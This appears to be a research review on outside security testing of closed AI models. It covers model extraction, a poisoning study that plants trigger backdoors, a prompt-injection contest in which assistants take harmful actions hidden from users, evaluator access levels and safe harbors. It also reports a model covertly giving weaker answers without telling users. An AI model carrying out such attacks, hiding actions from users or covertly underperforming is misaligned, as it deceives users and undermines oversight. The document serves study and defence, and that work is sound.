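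Finlayson and colleagues had argued that companies should consider leaving the features in place. The measurements that reveal a model's width also produce a fingerprint that outsiders can use to detect unannounced updates. If a model's outputs change but its fingerprint doesn't, the company has probably edited the hidden instructions or retrained only part of the model. If the fingerprint changes too, the company has probably fine-tuned the whole model. Regular testing of a model's behavior can't distinguish these cases. The repair protected a trade secret but made a promising way to check on companies more expensive.

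Finlayson and colleagues thought the benefits outweighed the harm, since a competitor can't rebuild a model from its width. Carlini and colleagues worried more that someone might extend the attack to recover more of the model, although they saw no obvious way to do so. A company could satisfy both groups by limiting the features for everyone except approved researchers.

Token probabilities have since become hard to get from closed models. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that only 164 of 710 working API endpoints (23 percent) returned them in a test on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, reports that Claude has never returned them and that Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaves GPT as the only one of the three families that still offers them.

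Companies have a reason besides the 2024 attack to withhold token probabilities, which also make a model easier to distill. Hsiao gives no reason for Google's decision. The loss also matters less for some purposes than it used to. When recent GPT models grade writing, Hsiao finds that asking them to rate their confidence can work better than using their token probabilities. But security researchers still need the probabilities to measure how close a model came to refusing a request.

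### Poisoning 72 models

Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, jointly tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in a model with a fixed number of documents, however much data the model trains on (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Researchers had usually assumed that the attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

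Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, and they trained every combination three times. The backdoor was harmless. A trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish, but without the phrase the model behaved normally. One hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size. In the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data. At 0.1 percent, a rate used in earlier research, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

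Experiments with fine-tuning gave a similar result. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Increasing the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The study provides strong evidence about simple backdoors but weaker evidence about the danger to commercial products. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

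This is the best example of partners achieving something they might not have achieved separately. According to the paper's list of contributions, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI and Oxford ran the experiments that led to the main hypothesis. Javier Rando, of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, designed and ran the 72-model experiment with advice from two Anthropic colleagues. Alexandra Souly of AISI did most of the remaining tests.

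Few universities could have afforded the largest experiment. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per weight for every token, or roughly 2.5 × 10²³ calculations for all 72 models. A single Nvidia H100 processor running at 40 percent of its peak speed would need about 175,000 hours to do them. Even at $2 an hour, the training would cost about $350,000. Anthropic could have run the experiment without partners, but the idea for it came from researchers at public institutes.

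### A public contest against 13 models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attackers who adapt to a defense can get past published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. One way to find such attackers is to offer prizes. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a contest in March and April 2025 in which people attacked 22 models, some not yet released. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) lists AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the contest's sponsors.

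*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest, again sponsored by AISI and several developers. The work is only loosely a partnership with universities. Its authors work at Gray Swan, three developers and two government institutes, and only one of them also lists a university, Carnegie Mellon. The outside participants were the 464 contestants, who competed for $40,000 in prizes.

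The contestants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each, an assistant used tools, wrote code or operated a computer, and the attacker controlled part of the material it read. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the assistant took a harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. The organizers hid the models' names.

Out of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants still beat Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted toward the results, so a low rate didn't mean that a model was safe. But contestants could see the conversation in advance and knew which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper limit for attacks of this kind.

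The team then reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model to see how well they transferred. The results depended heavily on where an attack came from:

| Model the attacks had first beaten | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5; 25–64% on the more vulnerable models |

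A researcher who finds an attack on a weakly defended open model has learned little about the best-defended closed models, but a flaw in a well-defended closed model is likely to exist in open models too. The top left figure is below 100 percent because some attacks failed when the team repeated them on the same model.

A university could pay for access to most of these models, but it would struggle to recruit hundreds of attackers or get rival companies to agree on the scenarios. In the 2025 contest, only the developers could provide the unreleased models. After the later contest, each participating company received the attacks on its own models so that it could improve them. When the attacks were rerun, 16 percent succeeded against Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro, though there is no evidence that the contest caused the improvement.

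Gray Swan has kept holding these contests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about a model from the company Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026. Reflection and other developers are also sponsoring a three-week contest against the assistants that companies sell.

### Who controlled the work

The developers of the tested models had different roles in these studies. OpenAI only received advance notice of the ChatGPT paper, while people from three competing developers helped write the contest paper.

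| Study | Role of the developers | What stayed private | What outsiders can still repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | OpenAI had no author on the paper and received 90 days' notice | The flaw, until the notice period ended | The tests on open models; OpenAI has withdrawn the 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Carlini and colleagues (2024) | OpenAI gave permission, checked the results and had one author | The widths of two models | The tests on open models |
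| Souly and colleagues | An Anthropic researcher ran the largest experiment | The code and poisoned data | The experiments on open models, using new code; the 72-model experiment only at great expense |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 17 of the 31 authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta, which all had models in the contest | All but 95 of the successful attacks | The scenarios, using new attacks |

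The need for permission can determine which models a study covers. The 2024 team chose its own question, having thought of the method in 2020, but it attacked only five OpenAI models because those were the only commercial models for which it could get permission in advance. It did not attack Google's PaLM-2, which had the same weakness, even though most of the team worked for Google DeepMind.

The funding is harder to trace. Sponsors funded the contest. Souly and colleagues thank the British government and two publicly funded computing centers, but they don't say who paid to train the 72 models, which was probably the study's largest expense. Readers therefore can't tell how much the study depended on Anthropic's money.

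The companies and their partners had sensible reasons for delay and secrecy. If a team publishes a working attack on a product, anyone can use it until the company repairs the flaw. OpenAI allowed the 2024 team to publish the widths of three older models because it had since retired them. Souly and colleagues withheld their code to avoid helping attackers. They published the finding because defenders who know what to look for can inspect their own data and models.

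These reasons are stronger for some secrets than for others. Withholding thousands of working prompt injections protects people who use the products. Disclosing the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo is much less dangerous, and the University of Southern California team published an estimate for a closely related version anyway. Independent researchers came across the ChatGPT flaw while Nasr and colleagues were still preparing to report it. A company that asks for secrecy should therefore assume it has limited time before someone else finds the same thing.

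Academics got the least information from the contest. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the data, and each participating company received the attacks on its own models and on the open ones. The public got the testing software and 95 attacks on Qwen, which were safe to publish because they had failed on every closed model. A researcher who studied only those 95 would wrongly conclude that attacks on open models never transfer to closed ones, when many of the attacks that Gray Swan kept private do. Gray Swan will test a model against its larger set on request, but researchers then depend on the company.

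### Whether company ties shape the results

Most of these papers exist only because companies did not suppress every embarrassing result. Google employees reported a weakness in Google's own API, and an OpenAI employee helped write a paper about extracting part of OpenAI's models. Amazon helped design the contest scenarios, yet 51 percent of the rerun attacks succeeded against its Nova 1 Premier, nearly the worst result of any model.

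Anthropic also helped design the scenarios, and its models did best. Hiding the models' names from contestants made favoritism harder, but some scenarios could still have happened to suit one company's training. The organizers also turned off extended reasoning for most models but left it on for three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. In a separate comparison, Kimi K2 resisted attacks slightly better with reasoning on, so this difference probably doesn't explain Gemini's poor score. The inconsistent settings do make small differences between models harder to interpret.

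Company ties may influence what researchers recommend more than what they measure. The two 2024 teams agreed about the weakness, but the team with industry members concentrated on preventing the attack, while the university team wanted to preserve a way of checking on companies. We would expect this difference if employment affects judgment, but two papers can't show that employment caused it.

The studies also involve many of the same people. Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the GPT-2, ChatGPT, 2024 extraction and poisoning papers, first at Google and then at Anthropic. Eric Wallace worked on the GPT-2 and ChatGPT papers while at Berkeley and on the 2024 extraction paper at OpenAI. Javier Rando and Xander Davies contributed to both the poisoning study and the contest. These researchers know one another and have earned the companies' trust, which may help explain why OpenAI let some of them attack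 its models. It might refuse a doctoral student without such contacts.

These examples can't show how often a company delays a study indefinitely or never allows it to begin, because such a study would not appear among them. Medicine has a similar problem with unpublished drug trials. Leading medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients, so that others can notice if the results never appear. Companies and universities could register joint security studies in the same way, stating who is paying and who may delay publication. The entry could leave out the suspected flaw until the company has had time to repair it.

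## How outsiders can get access and legal protection without a public release

Structured access lets researchers see more of a closed model, while a safe harbor protects them from lawsuits and suspended accounts. Many researchers need both, because a team can't use deep access once the company closes its account, and protection from lawsuits alone doesn't let researchers see how a filter works.

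### Staff, invited evaluators and independent researchers

First-party testing is testing by a developer's own staff, such as its red team. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a review supported by the Mozilla Foundation, calls outside research second-party if the developer authorizes and assists it, and third-party if it is fully independent.

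A university group does second-party research if a company invites it to test an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement. The same group does third-party research if it buys an ordinary account after the release and chooses its own attacks.

Many people use "third-party" more loosely, for any tester outside the company, including firms under contract, so a reader who sees that a model passed a third-party evaluation should check who picked the testers and whether the developer could stop them from publishing. Harrington and Vermeulen found that developers mostly invited outsiders to study risks the developers already considered important, especially biological ones, and expected strict confidentiality. A group interested in prompt injection might never be invited.

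### Matching access to the experiment

Bucknall and Trager based their proposal for a research API on what researchers need. They divide access into five kinds: sampling a model's output, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and getting information or materials such as its training data. A developer can offer some of these without the others. For example, a researcher could switch off one part of a model to see whether the model stops refusing requests, without reading the weights in that part. A service could also train a probe, a small program that predicts something about the model from its internal activity, and show the researcher only the predictions.

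Outsiders could run experiments on a model's internals through a service, without taking a copy of the model. Researchers interviewed by Bucknall and Trager disagreed about how much such a service would reveal. One thought it could map which parts of a model do what without revealing the underlying numbers. Another objected that any such service would disclose the number and size of the model's components.

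The research API that Bucknall and Trager recommend would not support every security experiment. The few robustness papers in their sample relied heavily on fine-tuning and on gradients, which measure how a small change to each weight would affect the model's performance on a chosen task. Gradients are not among the API's core features, so an API designed for AI safety research in general could leave out something that people who study attacks need.

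Developers could provide some of the most useful help with very little computing power. One team studying the effects of instruction tuning (fine-tuning a model to follow instructions) declined to compare OpenAI's InstructGPT with GPT-3 because it couldn't find out whether the two had started from the same base model. OpenAI later published a list matching the models in its papers to their API names, which one interviewee called "hugely helpful".

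Even a model's size can be commercially sensitive, because it may give competitors a target. Bucknall and Trager therefore suggest giving many researchers shallow access and reserving the most sensitive access for a trusted few, who might sign confidentiality agreements. A board independent of the company's research could decide who qualifies. But they acknowledge that researchers who receive secret information may be unable to publish results that depend on it. A paper might explain why a defense failed but leave out the information readers need to check the explanation.

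OpenMined, which develops privacy tools, has proposed that researchers write their test code using a mock version of the system and then have the code run remotely on the real one. This suits a fixed set of tests better than a search for new attacks, because a person searching for attacks often chooses each attempt after reading the previous reply.

### Three access levels and the EU Code of Practice

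The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and test them against attacks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how signatories should do this. It calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators, which may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something more innovative, but it doesn't specify what access they should get in each case.

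*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels to fill this gap. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time to test it. Each higher level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Working days | Matching standard in the Code |
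|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Inputs and outputs, the model's written reasoning, a version without refusal training, and filters that testers can switch off | The hidden instructions, the dual-use topics in the training data, and the design and performance of the safeguards | At least 20 | Best practice |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, a choice of methods for picking tokens, and the filters' responses | The methods behind the company's own tests, and the settings of the product and its tools | At least 20 | The state of the art |
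| AL3 | Internal activity, gradients and direct access to the filters | Details of the training data, full internal test reports, and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 | More innovative |

The last column is an interpretation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the Code leaves room for disagreement, and that following best practice or the state of the art doesn't necessarily satisfy it, so a company can't assume that offering AL1 will protect it from a regulator.

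The labels can also mislead. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as black-box access with minimal information, but it includes the filters' design, which they classify elsewhere as substantial disclosure. An AL1 tester would know far more about a product's safeguards than any customer does.

Evaluators have often had much less time than the Code recommends. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release had a week or less. Charnock and colleagues know of no leading developer that has given evaluators more than 20 days. They also know of no external white-box test of a closed model.

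Companies have offered the main features of AL2, though not necessarily together. OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI several versions of their safeguards, along with details such as known weaknesses and the scores their filters assigned. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading developers. But both institutes are government bodies, so this doesn't show that a university could get the same terms.

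### One university team at each level

Suppose a university team wants to test a company's claim that its chatbot won't write fraudulent emails, and has prepared 1,000 inputs designed to get past the safeguards. The results below are invented.

With an ordinary account, 20 of the 1,000 attacks succeed. The team can report a 2 percent success rate for the product, but it can't tell whether the model or a filter stopped the other 980. It also risks losing its account.

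At AL1, the team repeats the test with the filter off, and 300 attacks succeed, so the model alone stopped 700. The filter had caught 280 of the 300 attacks that got past the model, or about 93 percent. The team then tries the version without refusal training. If it also fails to write a convincing email, some of the 700 failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than a refusal. A leak at this level could expose the successful attacks, and a thief with the team's password could use the unrestricted version for real fraud.

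At AL2, the team can measure failures too rare to find by trial and error. Suppose that, for one input, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting its reply by agreeing to help. The team would have to send that input about 30,000 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing this at least once, since 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. If the API returns the probability of that opening, a few queries are enough. The team can also check whether refusals survive fine-tuning, and use the filter's responses to look for harmful requests that it only just caught. An outsider who obtained the team's files might now learn how to fine-tune the refusals away. Token probabilities can also reveal details of the model's design, as the two extraction studies in 2024 showed.

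At AL3, the team can look for causes. It might learn that the filter misses mostly Portuguese emails and that the company's safety training data contains few Portuguese examples. With gradients, it can search systematically for inputs that defeat the safeguards and find weaknesses that ordinary prompting would miss. A leak could be serious, because the team may now have the filter's exact thresholds and the company's collection of attacks. Someone could use these to plan an attack on the product and test it in private.

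Even a team with AL3 access can't prove that the safeguards are unbreakable. If it finds no successful attack, its result is stronger evidence than the same result from an ordinary account, because it could try more powerful methods. But it needs enough time to use them. Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information has little value to evaluators who have only a few days to read it. Deeper access can save some time by reducing the number of samples a test needs, but the team still needs time to design new attacks.

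### What evaluators could leak

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examine these risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense research institute. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from the leading developers. The paper's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each type of access would help someone cause each kind of harm, including model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. A high rating means that the attack would be much harder without that access.

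Permission to change a model's internals received the highest risk ratings overall, because an attacker could use it to remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Ordinary queries and test results were among the least risky types of access. Even so, someone who can only send queries may collect enough output to train an imitation, and a list of known weaknesses helps an attacker decide what to try.

Hurel and colleagues also found that stolen credentials, and access that remains active after a project ends, increase the danger at every level. Leftover access is a particular risk at universities because students come and go. A doctoral student who graduates in June may still have a working key in September. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, which would prevent this without limiting the research.

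Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative; they are expert judgments, not measurements of how often evaluators leak information. Several of their real examples did not involve outside testers, such as the former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets. In the most relevant case, Meta gave approved researchers the weights of LLaMA in February 2023, and the full model then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a good reason to keep a closed model on the developer's servers, but a weaker reason to deny researchers access to it there.

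Some recommended precautions could hinder good research. Hurel and colleagues suggest contracts that require evaluators to destroy data and forbid them to log output in ways that resemble distillation. But a security team needs its logs so that others can check the scoring, and a large test can produce many thousands of outputs, so logging them could resemble distillation. The contract could instead list the records the team may keep and have an independent archive hold the most sensitive ones.

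### What company programs offered in 2024

When Harrington and Vermeulen finished their review of six developers in August 2024, companies were helping academics mainly by subsidizing API use. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection accepted applications, in which researchers had to describe themselves and their project. Anthropic took about four weeks to answer, and OpenAI took four to six. Harrington and Vermeulen found the selection process somewhat unclear.

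US-based researchers could also apply to a pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a publicly funded program that distributes computing power and API credits. OpenAI donated $1.25 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models including GPT-4. Anthropic also contributed credits, but researchers could not use them to study model safety.

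Credits let a team run more tests, but they don't give it deeper access to the model. Many of the APIs offered fine-tuning in 2024, but researchers often had no access to base models (models before fine-tuning) or to the filters around a product. The leading developers also kept their training data private.

Companies can exempt testers from their usual enforcement when they want to. For a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and OpenAI supplied special APIs and did not ban participants for inappropriate prompts. The organizers provided secure laptops and a process for reporting flaws. The arrangement lasted only for the event, but a university could run a similar supervised laboratory all year.

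### Suspended accounts

Outside such events, a researcher who tries to make a chatbot misbehave looks much like an attacker. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. He lost hundreds of dollars in fees and had difficulty opening new accounts because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

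Longpre and colleagues withheld most of the other cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders can't judge how common suspensions were or whether some were justified. Harrington and Vermeulen thought enforcement rates were fairly low, but even rare suspensions can discourage people who can't predict them. Of the seven companies Longpre and colleagues examined, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process.

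To avoid trouble, some of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted delayed their work until others had tried something similar. Some chose milder attacks or shared their results only with close contacts. These accounts came from people who had gone ahead with safety research, so they leave out anyone the risk deterred completely. A weakness that offends a company's moderators may therefore get less attention than it deserves.

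### What the law already protects

In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who use a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. The Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that someone entitled to use a system doesn't violate the Act merely by doing so for an improper purpose. The ruling should help a researcher with a valid account, but it doesn't settle whether every attack on a language model is lawful.

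The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing. OpenAI has already called model testing by the *New York Times* "hacking", when it asked a court to dismiss part of the newspaper's copyright lawsuit.

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act creates another risk, because it allows lawsuits against people who bypass technical controls on access to copyrighted works. Researchers asked for an exemption to study bias and other problems in generative AI. The Librarian of Congress declined in October 2024, on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, which an exemption would not change.

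In the EU, security researchers' legal protection can depend on the country. A 2013 directive requires member states to criminalize attacks on information systems but only suggests that they provide legal ways to find and report flaws. The more recent Cyber Resilience Act encourages governments to adopt guidelines against prosecuting security researchers and to exempt them from civil liability, but it does so in a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duty by itself.

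The AI Act doesn't give researchers a general right to examine closed models either. The access that companies promise under the Code is for external evaluators who help assess and monitor a model's risks. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lets researchers request data from very large online platforms. Two research groups, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, used this law to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses its Copilot assistant. This data can help identify risks, but researchers would still need permission to attack a model.

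### Legal and technical safe harbors

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies close these gaps with two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, in which a company would agree not to sue researchers who follow its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bring no claim against them for bypassing technical controls, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued them, the company would make it known that they had acted in good faith.

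A technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A promise not to sue doesn't do this, so a company could still close a doctoral student's account halfway through an experiment. Under a technical safe harbor, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalize good-faith testing. It would restore any account it suspended by mistake and offer a transparent appeals process, and it could not restrict research merely because the results might harm its business.

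Meta and Anthropic already offered narrower safe harbors in early 2024, but they reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbor is that companies give up this discretion. Otherwise a company decides whether to protect the person who found an embarrassing flaw in its own product.

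A company can give up its right to sue researchers, but it can't prevent a criminal prosecution, and producing some kinds of images is illegal even in a test. HackerOne, which runs programs for reporting security flaws, published a safe harbor framework for AI research in January 2026. Developers could adopt it instead of writing their own rules, but it protects researchers only when they test systems from companies that have adopted it.

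### Would safe harbor shelter attackers?

A criminal could claim to be a researcher, and a company that trusted the claim might leave a dangerous account open. Longpre and colleagues answer that protection should depend on what people do, not on what they call themselves. Their proposed rules require researchers to:

- test only the systems that the company has listed
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
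- avoid disrupting the service or harming its users
- stop if they come across private data, report it at once and delete their copies

A legal safe harbor would not protect someone who used a jailbreak to defraud people, because they would have broken these rules and could still be sued. It also would not make fraud much more attractive, since criminals already ignore terms of service and try to hide their identities.

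It is less convincing for the technical promise. A court can examine someone's conduct months later, but a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving, and it can't take back a harmful answer if it decides wrongly. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty and propose two ways to handle it.

One option is to let universities, nonprofits or NAIRR approve researchers in advance. Each institution would have its own API keys, so the company could trace misuse and hold the institution responsible. Meta has used a similar arrangement for research on its social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. The company would no longer choose individual researchers, but it could still exclude institutions that criticize it. An institution that has to answer for misuse may also turn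 away unaffiliated testers, some of whom find serious flaws.

The other option is to review suspensions afterwards, ideally with independent reviewers. The company could still block a suspicious account immediately, and a genuine researcher could regain access by showing a research plan and test records. This gives attackers little extra opportunity, but it helps researchers only if the review is quick. A month's suspension can ruin a study of a model snapshot that the company is about to retire. Advance approval suits planned projects with dangerous tests, while appeals are more useful to people who find a flaw by accident.

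### Reporting flaws to more than one company

Researchers with legal protection still need somewhere to report the model flaws they find, and coordinated disclosure had few settled rules in 2024. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about when to notify a company and whether to publish the inputs they had used. Companies also differed in how they handled reports and whether they replied.

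In 2025 Longpre and other researchers proposed standard flaw reports, broad disclosure programs, and shared channels for passing reports to everyone affected. A standard report could record the exact model snapshot, the settings, the number of attempts and how many succeeded. These details would help the company reproduce the problem, and many published papers leave them out.

A broad program would accept reports of jailbreaks and other harmful model behavior as well as stolen passwords and faulty code. A shared channel matters most when a weakness affects several models. Without one, a researcher who discovers such a weakness may have to find the right contact at every developer and agree on a separate deadline with each, and the companies that build products on those models may never hear about it.

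Sharing a report more widely also gives more people a chance to leak it before anyone has fixed the flaw. The channel could first send a general description to everyone who may be affected, and release the working attack only to those who need it to test a repair. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to agree before testing starts on how to handle dangerous discoveries. The contracts they suggest would require evaluators to report certain dangerous capabilities to the developer within a fixed number of hours, and would include safe harbor terms for good-faith research.

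## Whether researchers can rely on access that can be withdrawn

During 2026, people lost access to closed models, or to some of their capabilities, because of developers' decisions, a US government order and, according to OpenAI, a technical fault. Even Britain's official testers could not count on getting access to new models. Many of those affected were using the models to protect other software, but anyone who studies a closed model's own weaknesses faces the same risks.

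### Who got into the restricted programs

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. The named launch partners were mostly technology and security companies, plus the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also admitted 40 or more organizations that it did not name. These could include a university, but Anthropic described them all as builders or maintainers of critical software.

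In June, Anthropic extended the program to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of these organizations could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Potential harm is a sensible basis for choosing who should repair software first, and the earlier partners had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But a university lab that studies jailbreaks would not qualify on that basis, because nobody else depends on its code. Anthropic said it planned to give priority to safety testers, among others, in a later expansion.

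OpenAI admitted people more freely. Its Trusted Access for Cyber program, which began in February, relies mainly on checking users' identities. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that by April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. OpenAI still gave its most permissive model first to vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers, and its first list of participants included no university.

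Individual academics may have qualified for OpenAI's trusted access by proving who they were. But people with that access must still follow OpenAI's usual policies and terms of service, so permission to look for flaws in other software does not by itself allow them to attack the model.

Universities have done better in programs for general scientific work. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI offered 100,000 academics free use of its most advanced models through 2027, and that each of them can invite four collaborators. A doctoral student can plan around an end date more than a year away. But the program is meant to help people make discoveries in fields such as mathematics, not to test the models' safeguards.

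Anthropic has since made its strongest models easier to apply for. Security teams can request Claude Mythos 5.2 through one verification program and life scientists through another, but Anthropic lists no program for people who want to test the model itself. By default, it also keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. A team testing the model's safeguards with unpublished attacks would therefore leave copies of those attacks with Anthropic.

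### A limit that users could not see

On June 2, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level hacking abilities to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer did either. On June 9, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public, saying its new safeguards were now sufficient. A researcher who had planned a summer project around the first statement would have had to reconsider the plan a week later.

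Claude Fable 5 was also released with a limit on help with advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, traces the limit to a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card. The model would deliberately give weaker answers to such requests without telling the user. When its limits on cybersecurity and biology applied, by contrast, users saw a notice that a less powerful model was taking over.

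Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic and argued that enforcing the restriction this way would avoid helping the people most willing to break its terms. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* states that the company had not documented the limit at all, but Goldman quotes the system card, which disclosed it. Few users would read that document to the end, and Anthropic did not tell them when the limit was affecting a particular answer.

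Lambert, who relies on leading models for his own research, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Within about a day of the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the limit visible, but did not remove it. Engadget, citing Wired, reported that the company would alert users when it refused a request or passed it to a less capable model. Anthropic also warned that a larger number of harmless requests might trigger the limit while it refined the system.

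In an experiment, it matters a great deal whether a limit is hidden or visible. Suppose a team compares Fable 5 with an open model as a programming assistant for building defenses. It gives both models 200 tasks, half of which involve training a language model. The open model completes 70 percent of each half. Fable 5 completes 80 percent of the ordinary tasks but, because of the hidden limit, only 40 percent of the training tasks. Its overall score is 60 percent, so the team reports that the open model is the better programmer. Repeating the experiment would not expose the mistake, because the limit would lower the score every time.

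If Fable 5 marks the restricted answers, the team can report the two halves separately. Readers then learn that Fable 5 is better at ordinary programming and that Anthropic restricts its help with training models. Recording the snapshot would not be enough, because its name doesn't identify which answers Anthropic has weakened.

The 0.03 percent estimate would also be little reassurance to this team, because it is an average over all of Anthropic's customers, most of whom never train a language model. A laboratory that trains models every day could hit the limit constantly.

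Anthropic's reversal therefore solved the measurement problem, because researchers can now tell when the company is restricting them. Access is still a problem because a group that wants help training a more secure model may be refused, and Anthropic decides which projects count as advanced AI development.

### The June export order

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and those who work for Anthropic. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 p.m. To make sure it complied, the company disabled both models for every customer, but it left its other models running. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official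 confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

Peter Swire, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology who advised the Clinton and Obama administrations, doubts that the effect on Americans was an accident. In Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*, he says the government used export law but that its "real goal was to block use by everyone". Another explanation is that Anthropic had no quick way to find out each user's nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need nationality checks. These checks would be especially disruptive at universities, where members of one laboratory often come from several countries and some might be unable to run an experiment that their colleagues could.

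The government did not explain its security concern in detail, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that the administration acted after a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and amid worries about Chinese access to Mythos. People familiar with Amazon's research said the company had found a way to make Fable 5 write proofs of concept, programs that demonstrate that a software flaw is real. Attackers can build on these programs, but security teams also use them to understand and repair flaws.

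Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had found only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It added that its own staff, AISI and other outside testers had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic had never claimed that narrower jailbreaks were impossible, and it suspected that no developer could yet prevent them all.

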